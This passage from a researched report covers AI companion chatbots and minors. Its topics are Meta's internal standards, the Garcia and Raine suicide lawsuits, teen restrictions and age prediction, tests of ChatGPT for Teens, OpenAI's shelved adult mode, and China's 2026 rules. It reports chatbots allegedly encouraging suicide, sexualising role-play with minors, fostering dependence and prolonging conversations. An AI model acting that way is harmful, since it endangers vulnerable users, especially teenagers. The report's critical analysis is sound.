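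The defence that only determined testers could produce such conversations became harder to maintain in August 2025, when Horwitz, by then at Reuters, published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child, but not descriptions of sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. The document noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal.

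Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That explanation is strange, because the rule had passed so many reviewers, though reviewers can miss a few lines in 200 pages. Better enforcement alone would not have fixed the problem seen in the earlier tests, because raters who followed the written standard would have accepted some romantic replies to children.

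Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit which characters they could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to all characters but keep them available to adults.

### Choice, opt-in and entertainment

The companies' main defence is that adults may choose their own entertainment. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* compare Grok's modes to a funny uncle, a struggling stand-up comic and a wizard, and say, "You direct the interaction with Grok." They add that everyone aged 13 and above should be free to use the service as they wish, within the law and without harming themselves or others. This argument is reasonable for adults who want to talk to a jealous anime girlfriend character or play Dungeons & Dragons with her. Researchers have measured only small harms in average users over a month, and a ban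 would take the role-play away from everyone.

The product fits the argument less well. At launch, users made a real choice by turning companions on in the settings. But choosing Ani did not mean agreeing to notifications that resume a sexual scene, and users did not see the instructions to keep a flagging conversation going. A person directing a story can normally stop without being prompted to return. xAI could have offered the same characters with notifications, streaks and levels off by default. Adults would still have had all of the fiction, though the company would have recorded fewer active seconds.

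An appeal to adult choice also requires knowing who is an adult, and Grok's age checks could not establish this when Common Sense Media tested them. xAI's own statement of principle applies to users from age 13. Meta had less excuse, because the Journal's testers used accounts registered to minors and Meta's written standards explicitly dealt with children.

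## Deaths, lawsuits and limits for minors, 2024 to 2026

Companies introduced most of their current limits on teenagers' use of characters after families sued over suicides. Two of those lawsuits are useful to compare because *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a role-play platform and *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general assistant. Public knowledge of the conversations comes mostly from the parties' own filings, and no jury has decided in either case whether a chatbot caused a death.

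### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had been struggling with his mental health. Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had sexual conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life. Screenshots in her complaint, described in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, show the chatbot asking whether he had considered suicide, then replying in a way that appeared to normalise it. The screenshots are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but the claim that its words led to his death remained an allegation.

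Garcia blamed the product's design as well as what the chatbot said. She argued for strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product is responsible for the harm it causes even if nobody proves carelessness. She alleged defects including characters made to seem human and a failure to check users' ages. She also sued Character.AI's two founders and Google. Fortune (2026) reports the claim that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working on Google's conversational model.

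Character.AI mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not ready to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and she let the product claims continue so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death.

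Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants settled with Garcia and in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas in January 2026, on terms that were not immediately public. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Conway's order remains an early opinion that other judges may consult but need not follow.

### Raine v. OpenAI

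The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it became a "suicide coach". On this account, his companion use grew out of ordinary help with schoolwork, without his choosing a companion persona.

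The plaintiffs therefore blame features of the assistant itself. A motion by plaintiffs in related cases, attached to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push towards longer conversations and round-the-clock availability. The model at issue is GPT-4o. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

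OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer many of his queries about self-harm and directed him to other people or crisis services more than 100 times. It has also argued that he broke its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission. The number of referrals doesn't settle much by itself, because a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. So many referrals also suggest that a conversation had been going badly for a long time.

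The rulings reported so far concern how the litigation is organised. On February 3, 2026, a judge coordinated the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. By August 4, the coordinated cases had passed to Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither ruling addresses whether GPT-4o was defective, and the case is still pending.

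The two cases call for different remedies. Character.AI could remove children's access to its characters and still offer them other things. OpenAI cannot remove memory and a pleasant manner as easily, because the memory that stores a teenager's confidences also stores their progress in chemistry revision. If the Raines are right, the assistant has to behave differently when the nature of a conversation changes, for example from schoolwork to personal confidences.

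The number of such claims is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which also helped bring the Raines' case, announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a similar claim against Google by a North Carolina couple, who blame Gemini, running on a school-issued laptop, for their 13-year-old daughter's obsession with it and her plan to end her life.

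### What teenagers describe

Lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the September 2026 study of teenagers and companion chatbots, covers a wider range of experiences, though its data are also limited.

The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and filtered them with keywords for attachment, distress and overuse. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each remaining post was probably by someone aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers. A model extracted quotations, and a check against the original posts removed any the model had altered. That left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers grouped into themes.

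Some accounts show how a persona's pretended feelings can make users feel obligated to it. One user felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot was not real. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. Others reported giving up sleep and schoolwork, or having a panic attack when they found the site down. In several accounts, the user asked for a parent figure or for comfort and the character turned the scene sexual, in one case after the user said they were underage.

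These posts cannot show how common any of this is among teenagers. The keywords favoured posts about trouble, and the instructions for extracting quotations prioritised dependence and distress, so the study was almost certain to find a large theme about dependence. A classifier guessed which posts were by teenagers, and nobody verified the users' ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it marked as teenage matched the reference label, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have been included. The study is more useful as a description of how such trouble can develop, though the researchers paraphrased the users' accounts to make them harder to trace.

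Common Sense Media (2025) states that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship. This much-quoted figure relies on a definition that includes emotional and mental health support, which makes it far broader than having an AI companion.

### Closing the characters

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement with these products, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC issued the orders under its section 6(b) power, which lets it gather information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to a public report or inform later enforcement, but the orders themselves did not restrict any product.

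In April, after testing Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and others, Common Sense Media concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them. On October 29, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit in steps. Teenagers kept access to entertainment formats, including a new one called Stories, in which the user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot unfolds.

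The change removed the main setting of the Garcia allegations, a private, open-ended conversation with one character that can turn to the user's own life. A story with set choices gives a lonely 14-year-old fewer openings to confide and the character fewer chances to answer badly. Violent or sexual plots remain possible, but a company can review a branching story more easily than a free conversation. The protection still depends on knowing which users are minors, and it doesn't cover a teenager who recreates the same character by typing its description into a general-purpose chatbot.

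The restrictions on minors also had drawbacks. Some users wrote on Reddit that they supported limits on sexual material but objected to losing everything else. One had used an app to manage their mental health but, as a minor, no longer could. Character.AI gave its users about four weeks' notice, more than Replika's users got in 2023 but still a short time to replace something they relied on.

In October 2025 Meta promised controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it instead paused teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The pause covers accounts with a teenage birth date and accounts that Meta suspects belong to teenagers, whatever age the user gave. Meta left its assistant, Meta AI, available to them, so the pause does not address a problem that Common Sense Media had found in late 2025. It tested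 Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, because they consistently failed to recognise common conditions.

### Guessing a user's age

All these limits depend on telling teenagers from adults. Asking for a birth date is easy to defeat, and asking everyone for identity documents is intrusive and drives people away. The compromise is *age prediction*, in which a model estimates from activity on an account whether its owner is under 18. OpenAI began applying its system to ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. It uses how old the account is, when the person is active, how they use the product, what they talk about and the age they gave.

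Such a system can mistake a teenager for an adult, leaving the teenager without the protections, or mistake an adult for a teenager, in which case the adult loses features and has to prove their age. If the system classifies users as teenagers on weaker evidence, it misses fewer teenagers but restricts more adults. OpenAI has said that it would rather mistake an adult for a teenager than the reverse, and it gives the teenage version to people whose age it is unsure of.

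The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical service with 10 million users, a tenth of them teenagers. The 5% error rate for adults is invented.

| | Treated as teenagers | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million teenagers | 880,000 | 120,000 |
| 9 million adults | 450,000 | 8,550,000 |

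The system classifies 120,000 teenagers as adults and places 450,000 adults in the teenage version, where they make up about a third of all users. More adults than teenagers are misclassified because there are many more adults, even though their error rate is less than half the rate for teenagers. An adult mode relies on the same sorting, so each teenager classified as an adult gains access to sexual text.

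The 12% error rate for all minors may also understate the rate in the cases that matter most, teenagers who register as adults. Teenagers who give their true age are easy to classify, but the system probably makes more errors with those who register as adults because they have already falsified one of the signals.

Adults whom ChatGPT wrongly places in the teenage version can restore the ordinary one by verifying their age through an outside identity service, in some countries with a government ID. This doesn't fix the opposite error, because teenagers mistaken for adults have no reason to report it. Verification also involves giving sensitive data to a product that people may have chosen for its privacy. When a companion platform put one of the Reddit users in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, the user stopped using the platform instead.

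### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI began moving users it believed to be 13 to 17 into a new version of its chatbot, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The new version adds instructions, filters and settings to ordinary ChatGPT and is not a separate app. Much of it concerns homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can block use at certain hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders.

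OpenAI's updated rules for how the model should treat under-18s bear most directly on companionship. The model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic. OpenAI also says that the model should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. These rules go further than removing a character from a menu because they apply to how the assistant itself behaves. They would rule out most of what Mira, the invented companion in the opening example, says to a user who has had a bad day.

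Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts that July and early August, before the launch. To compare the results, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch, until September 28, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. It published the findings in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help.

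The testers found little change in how ChatGPT handled companionship. Using accounts registered as 13 and 17, they asked 168 questions about friendship, feelings and growing up. Most of the answers matched the earlier ones, some almost word for word. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also gave a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned sleep. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when a tester described trouble with another person, but rarely when the trouble was attachment to ChatGPT.

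Some of these failures are minor, such as claiming to have a favourite colour. When a tester confessed to a crush, ChatGPT replied that it could not have one in return, as the rules require, and then offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. The filter was weaker when a question only assumed a relationship. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as the partner. It also said it would not act out a scene involving a gun, then began narrating one in the next sentence.

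The testers ran 201 prompts that called for a referral on accounts registered as 13.

| Response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm alone, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. For depression, it fell from 63% to 3%. Clinical reviewers still considered much of the advice sound and some of it better than before, and telling a parent may help a 13-year-old more than a phone number would. The drop in follow-up questions looks worse. Nearly every reply to these prompts included one before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards, and the questions had often checked whether the user was in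 immediate danger.

The comparison cannot prove that the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. Common Sense Media also did not measure how often its scorers agreed. Neither weakness does much to excuse the results after the launch, since teenagers get the combined output of the model and the settings. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. The group rated the new version an "Unacceptable" risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work.

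Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account and held conversations of up to an hour that disclosed a crisis from the start. No parent account received an alert. After reading a draft, OpenAI told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parental alerts work, and added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, which explains why they produced no alerts, but others had been linked for longer. Accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did produce four alerts in total. The three-hour wait also matters because a worried parent may well link the accounts on the evening that something is wrong.

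The testers also tried to trigger age prediction. Using several accounts registered with an age of 19, they wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, and said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week on a few new accounts is too little to estimate an error rate, and the system may need longer. Still, it is hard to see why it should need more evidence after a user has said they are 13 and ChatGPT has acknowledged it.

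On launch day, the columnist Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, had called the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows how to switch off the features that cause attachment and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The tests undercut the claim that OpenAI knows how to switch them off, since the features were not really off for teenagers either. His criticism about adults is harder to dismiss, because only Raine and one other of the eight cases in the motion to coordinate the ChatGPT lawsuits concern minors, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The others who died were 23, 26 and 48, so even a teen mode that worked perfectly would have left them in ordinary ChatGPT.

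## ChatGPT's adult mode, announced in 2025 and shelved in 2026

While OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's restrictions for teenagers, it was also planning to loosen them for adults. On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions in most cases. In the post, quoted in PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025), he promised a new version of ChatGPT within weeks that would "act like a friend" for anyone who wanted that. He also said that OpenAI would allow erotica starting in December for verified adults who asked for it, under the principle "treat adult users like adults".

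OpenAI had been considering the idea for more than a year. In 2024 it published the first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and wrote that it was exploring sexual and other mature content "in age-appropriate contexts". A spokesperson told Quartz at the time that the company had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the document to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts and described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

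The planned mode was much narrower than what Grok offered and would have had no equivalent of Ani. It would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI also meant to keep blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and any sexual content involving children. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* describes the plan as a rollback of restrictions more than a new feature.

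### From December to "indefinitely"

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, eight outside experts it had introduced hours before Altman's October post. All eight opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told them it intended to go ahead anyway.

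On March 9 OpenAI postponed the launch again. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the project was on hold indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

OpenAI has never formally cancelled adult mode. The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that in September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT could still refuse explicit requests. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The mode had still not launched by early December.

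### The case for letting adults choose

Altman defended the plan the day after he announced it. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote, comparing the proposed limits to those on R-rated films. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* quotes his argument that, as AI becomes more important in people's lives, letting them use it as they want is an important part of OpenAI's mission. He made exceptions for content that harms others and for users in a mental health crisis, but did not explain how ChatGPT would recognise such a crisis.

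Some users wanted the mode for creative work. A thread on OpenAI's own forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, called for an age-verified adult mode and an end to "sterilizing" art. The title was accurate, since the Model Spec had allowed some erotica for months while ChatGPT kept refusing requests for it. Someone writing a love scene for a novel doesn't need a chatbot that remembers personal details, and the evidence on emotional dependence gives little reason to refuse them.

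Another argument for adult mode is that people will have sexual chats with AI anyway, using products with fewer safeguards. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a post by a user of such models, points out that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. The writer had also tried models with no limits and found it easy to overstep their own boundaries and get hurt. On this view, a mainstream product with some limits would be an improvement. People do find ways around bans, and 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* describes users building AI boyfriends on Claude, Gemini and other services whether or not the terms allow it. It is less clear that many of them would have left a permissive app for a stricter ChatGPT, and the argument also depends on OpenAI's version being safer in practice.

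The comparison with films is weaker than it looks, because a film is the same for every viewer and then ends, while a chatbot adapts to the person, may remember them, and belongs to a company that gains when they come back. Jenny Kim, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that the investor Mark Cuban doubted the age checks would work and said nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be.

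Altman's earlier remarks also made his position awkward. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. After a five-second pause he answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Announcing erotic text two months later did not strictly contradict this, since text is not an avatar. He also insisted in October that OpenAI was not "usage-maxxing", although, according to The Decoder, he had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

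The relaxation depended on his claim about mental health. On October 3, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, which would leave 20 to 35 of every 100. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't obviously make it safe to relax the rules on intimate conversation two weeks later.

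### The case against

OpenAI's advisers warned that minors would find ways to access AI-generated erotica and that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One adviser referred to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot and said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

According to The Decoder, employees also feared that the mode would encourage compulsive use, draw users towards ever more extreme material and displace real relationships. Futurism reports that before OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, she told colleagues she opposed the plan. The company cited an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false", and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

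OpenAI also struggled with the engineering. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing that training proved difficult. When engineers used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This weakens the argument that ChatGPT would have been the careful alternative.

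Age prediction was no more reliable. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its system performed "in line with industry standards", but at the 12% error rate reported in March, about 12 million minors could have reached the erotic chats. That estimate is based on The Decoder's figure of about 100 million underage ChatGPT users a week.

Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They were more interested in a "super app" that combined ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses.

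### Which reasons OpenAI gave itself

OpenAI has publicly given two main reasons for holding back adult mode. On March 9, it said in a statement quoted by Futurism that it was delaying the feature to work on things that mattered to more users, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, it told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company also cited a lack of hard data. When TechCrunch asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026).

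Most of the more damaging details come from newspaper reports that rely largely on anonymous sources. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* notes this about the Financial Times article, the source of the claim that investors and staff were decisive. The Wall Street Journal's account of the advisers' meeting is more specific and includes the vote and the phrase "sexy suicide coach", but OpenAI has not published the advice.

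The timing suggests that the advisers' warnings alone did not persuade OpenAI to shelve the mode, since it heard them in January and carried on for two more months. It gave up in the same week that it closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT, neither of which involved erotica. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), saw "a pure business decision" by a company that did not want to alarm investors before a stock market listing. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the timing better than a new interest in research does. The explanations also overlap, because lawsuits over users' deaths are both a safety problem and a financial one.

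### Sex without attachment, and attachment without sex

The public argument often confused sexual content with emotional attachment to the chatbot. A couple might ask ChatGPT for an erotic story and never think of it again, while another user might be attached enough to a character to say good night to it every evening for a year without ever writing anything sexual. Many of the people who mourned GPT-4o had formed their bonds without an official erotic mode.

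A content filter can address only the lighthouse case, because it examines a piece of text and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category, such as explicit sex. "I missed you today" belongs to no such category. If that line is worrying, it is because the character has sent it 300 times to someone who no longer sees their friends, and a filter can't detect that from the sentence alone. A stricter filter would refuse the couple without affecting the nightly conversations.

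Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, drew the same distinction after Altman's announcement. In a personal post quoted by 404 Media, she called it unfortunate that people conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. She was more worried about the relationships, mainly because they could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o support her point.

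Sexual content and emotional attachment can reinforce each other, since sexual intimacy may deepen an existing bond. The advisers worried about this combination in a chatbot to which users had already formed intense attachments.

OpenAI shelved the erotica but kept working on a ChatGPT that could act like a friend, which Altman's October post had also mentioned. The "higher priority" work in the March 9 statement included "personality improvements, personalization, and making the experience more proactive". These features have ordinary uses, such as reminding a user about a deadline, but they are also the main features of a companion chatbot.

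OpenAI is right that data on sexual chats are scarce. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues assigned anyone to have them. A trial could separate the effects of explicit content from those of a warm manner by randomly assigning consenting adults to explicit or non-explicit stories, told by a warm or neutral chatbot. But Kirk and colleagues had already found that a friendlier manner increases attachment, and OpenAI did not need to wait for research on erotica to act on that finding.

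### What the companies' written rules cover

Although OpenAI shelved the mode, it has the most permissive rules on erotic text of the four companies compared here. Its Model Spec has allowed some erotic text since February 2025. OpenAI is much stricter for minors. It added principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), eight months before it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

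Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy bans erotic chats and depictions of sex acts. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allows for exceptions on artistic or educational grounds. Microsoft's code of conduct for businesses that build on its AI services bans both romantic and erotic chatbots. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in October 2025 that the company would not provide simulated erotica.

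Rules about reliance are less uniform. OpenAI tests its models for responses that encourage emotional reliance and reports the results alongside other safety measures. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support but should also care whether the person has other sources of it. Google's prohibited-use policy covers what people generate and has no comparable rule about how attached they become.

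The October 2026 Model Spec includes a more general principle that bears on attachment. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user might think on reflection and to raise it when appropriate, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. A chatbot following this rule could remind someone at 2 a.m. that they had wanted to sleep more, but it could not decide for them that the relationship was harmful.

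Suleyman's objection goes beyond sex and romance. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", systems that show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they have any. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by combining fluent conversation, an empathetic personality, long memory and claims of inner experience. He feared that many people would then believe it was conscious, become detached from reality and campaign for AI rights. He did not oppose companions as such, and Pi had been one. He proposed that companies stop presenting AI as conscious and design it not to claim feelings such as jealousy or a wish to go on living.

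This rule would prevent much that a content filter misses, including Ani's jealousy and Mira's afternoon of wondering about the user. But it is based on the assumption that the harm comes from believing in the character's inner life, and the "bounded personhood" that Manoli and colleagues found suggests that people can become attached without that belief. The trial by Kirk and colleagues cannot show how much the rule would help, because its friendly models both claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. A companion that never claimed to feel anything, but remembered everything and always asked about the user's day, might be nearly as hard to give up.

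## China's 2026 rules and the removal of characters from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao

China regulated emotional reliance on chatbots by law while American companies were writing their own policies on it. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. By then, three of the country's most-used chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, no longer offered *custom agents*, the characters that users build and talk to. The Measures did not require their removal, since they still allow such characters for adults.

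China's earlier rules dealt first with data and algorithms, then with content. 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) describes the Measures as a third stage, the governance of relationships. It argues that messages that are each acceptable can together amount to emotional manipulation, so a regulator has to look at how a product works and what its maker wants from it.

### The test of sustained emotional interaction

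The Measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. This includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so a tutoring service that provides it is still covered.

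The CAC's draft of December 27, 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) was broader. It covered any product that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people, and its scope clause had neither the word "sustained" nor a list of excluded services. The lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) suggested in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft's term "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. A shop's chatbot that sympathised about a lost parcel could arguably have fallen under the draft. The final text leaves it out because its emotional interaction is not sustained.

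The final text still does not specify how many days or messages make an interaction "sustained". This matters most for general-purpose chatbots. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, points out that people can also become dependent on an assistant such as ChatGPT, and questions whether regulators can draw the line by type of service. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find the definitions and the regulated parties unclear. They propose a general definition backed by a list of examples, and want special protection to depend on a user's mental state as well as age.

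### What providers have to do

シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of all 32 articles. The most important prohibition covers excessively pleasing users, inducing dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins these elements with "and", while Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. The difference would matter for a user who depends on a companion but whose relationships are unharmed. Another article partly covers such cases by forbidding providers to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

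Providers must ask users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, or they face or have suffered a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly notify the contact. The rules do not require staff to take over the conversation. The contact requirement is a drawback for adults who have told nobody about a companion, because they must name someone the company may one day call.

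The Measures prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Providers must identify minors and move them to a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Providers must also give users wrongly identified as minors a way to appeal.

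Providers have several duties to users of every age. They must make clear to users that the service is an AI, and repeat this prominently to those who show signs of dependence. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The relevant article of the rules applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins list it among the measures for users who show signs of addiction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, so a character that answered "goodnight" with "just one more story" could break this rule.

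Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. A provider needs separate consent to train models on the sensitive personal information in them, unless another law allows it to do so without consent. A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance or, if it cannot, publish a notice promptly. The Measures set no minimum notice period and do not require providers to help users move a character elsewhere.

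A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a humanlike service, adds humanlike features or makes a major technical change. It must also do so when a service has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Provincial regulators receive the report and review the paperwork every year. App stores must check the assessment and any required filings, and refuse, label, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Just Security considers it a weakness that the assessment's eight subjects do not include emotional dependence, the main danger that the Measures address.

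The rules set small fines. Authorities first apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on personal data. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations or other services. If a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm.

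### How the three assistants removed their agents

Tencent was the first to remove the feature, taking it out of Yuanbao on June 30. Doubao announced the feature's removal on the evening of July 3, and Qwen followed the next day.

| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
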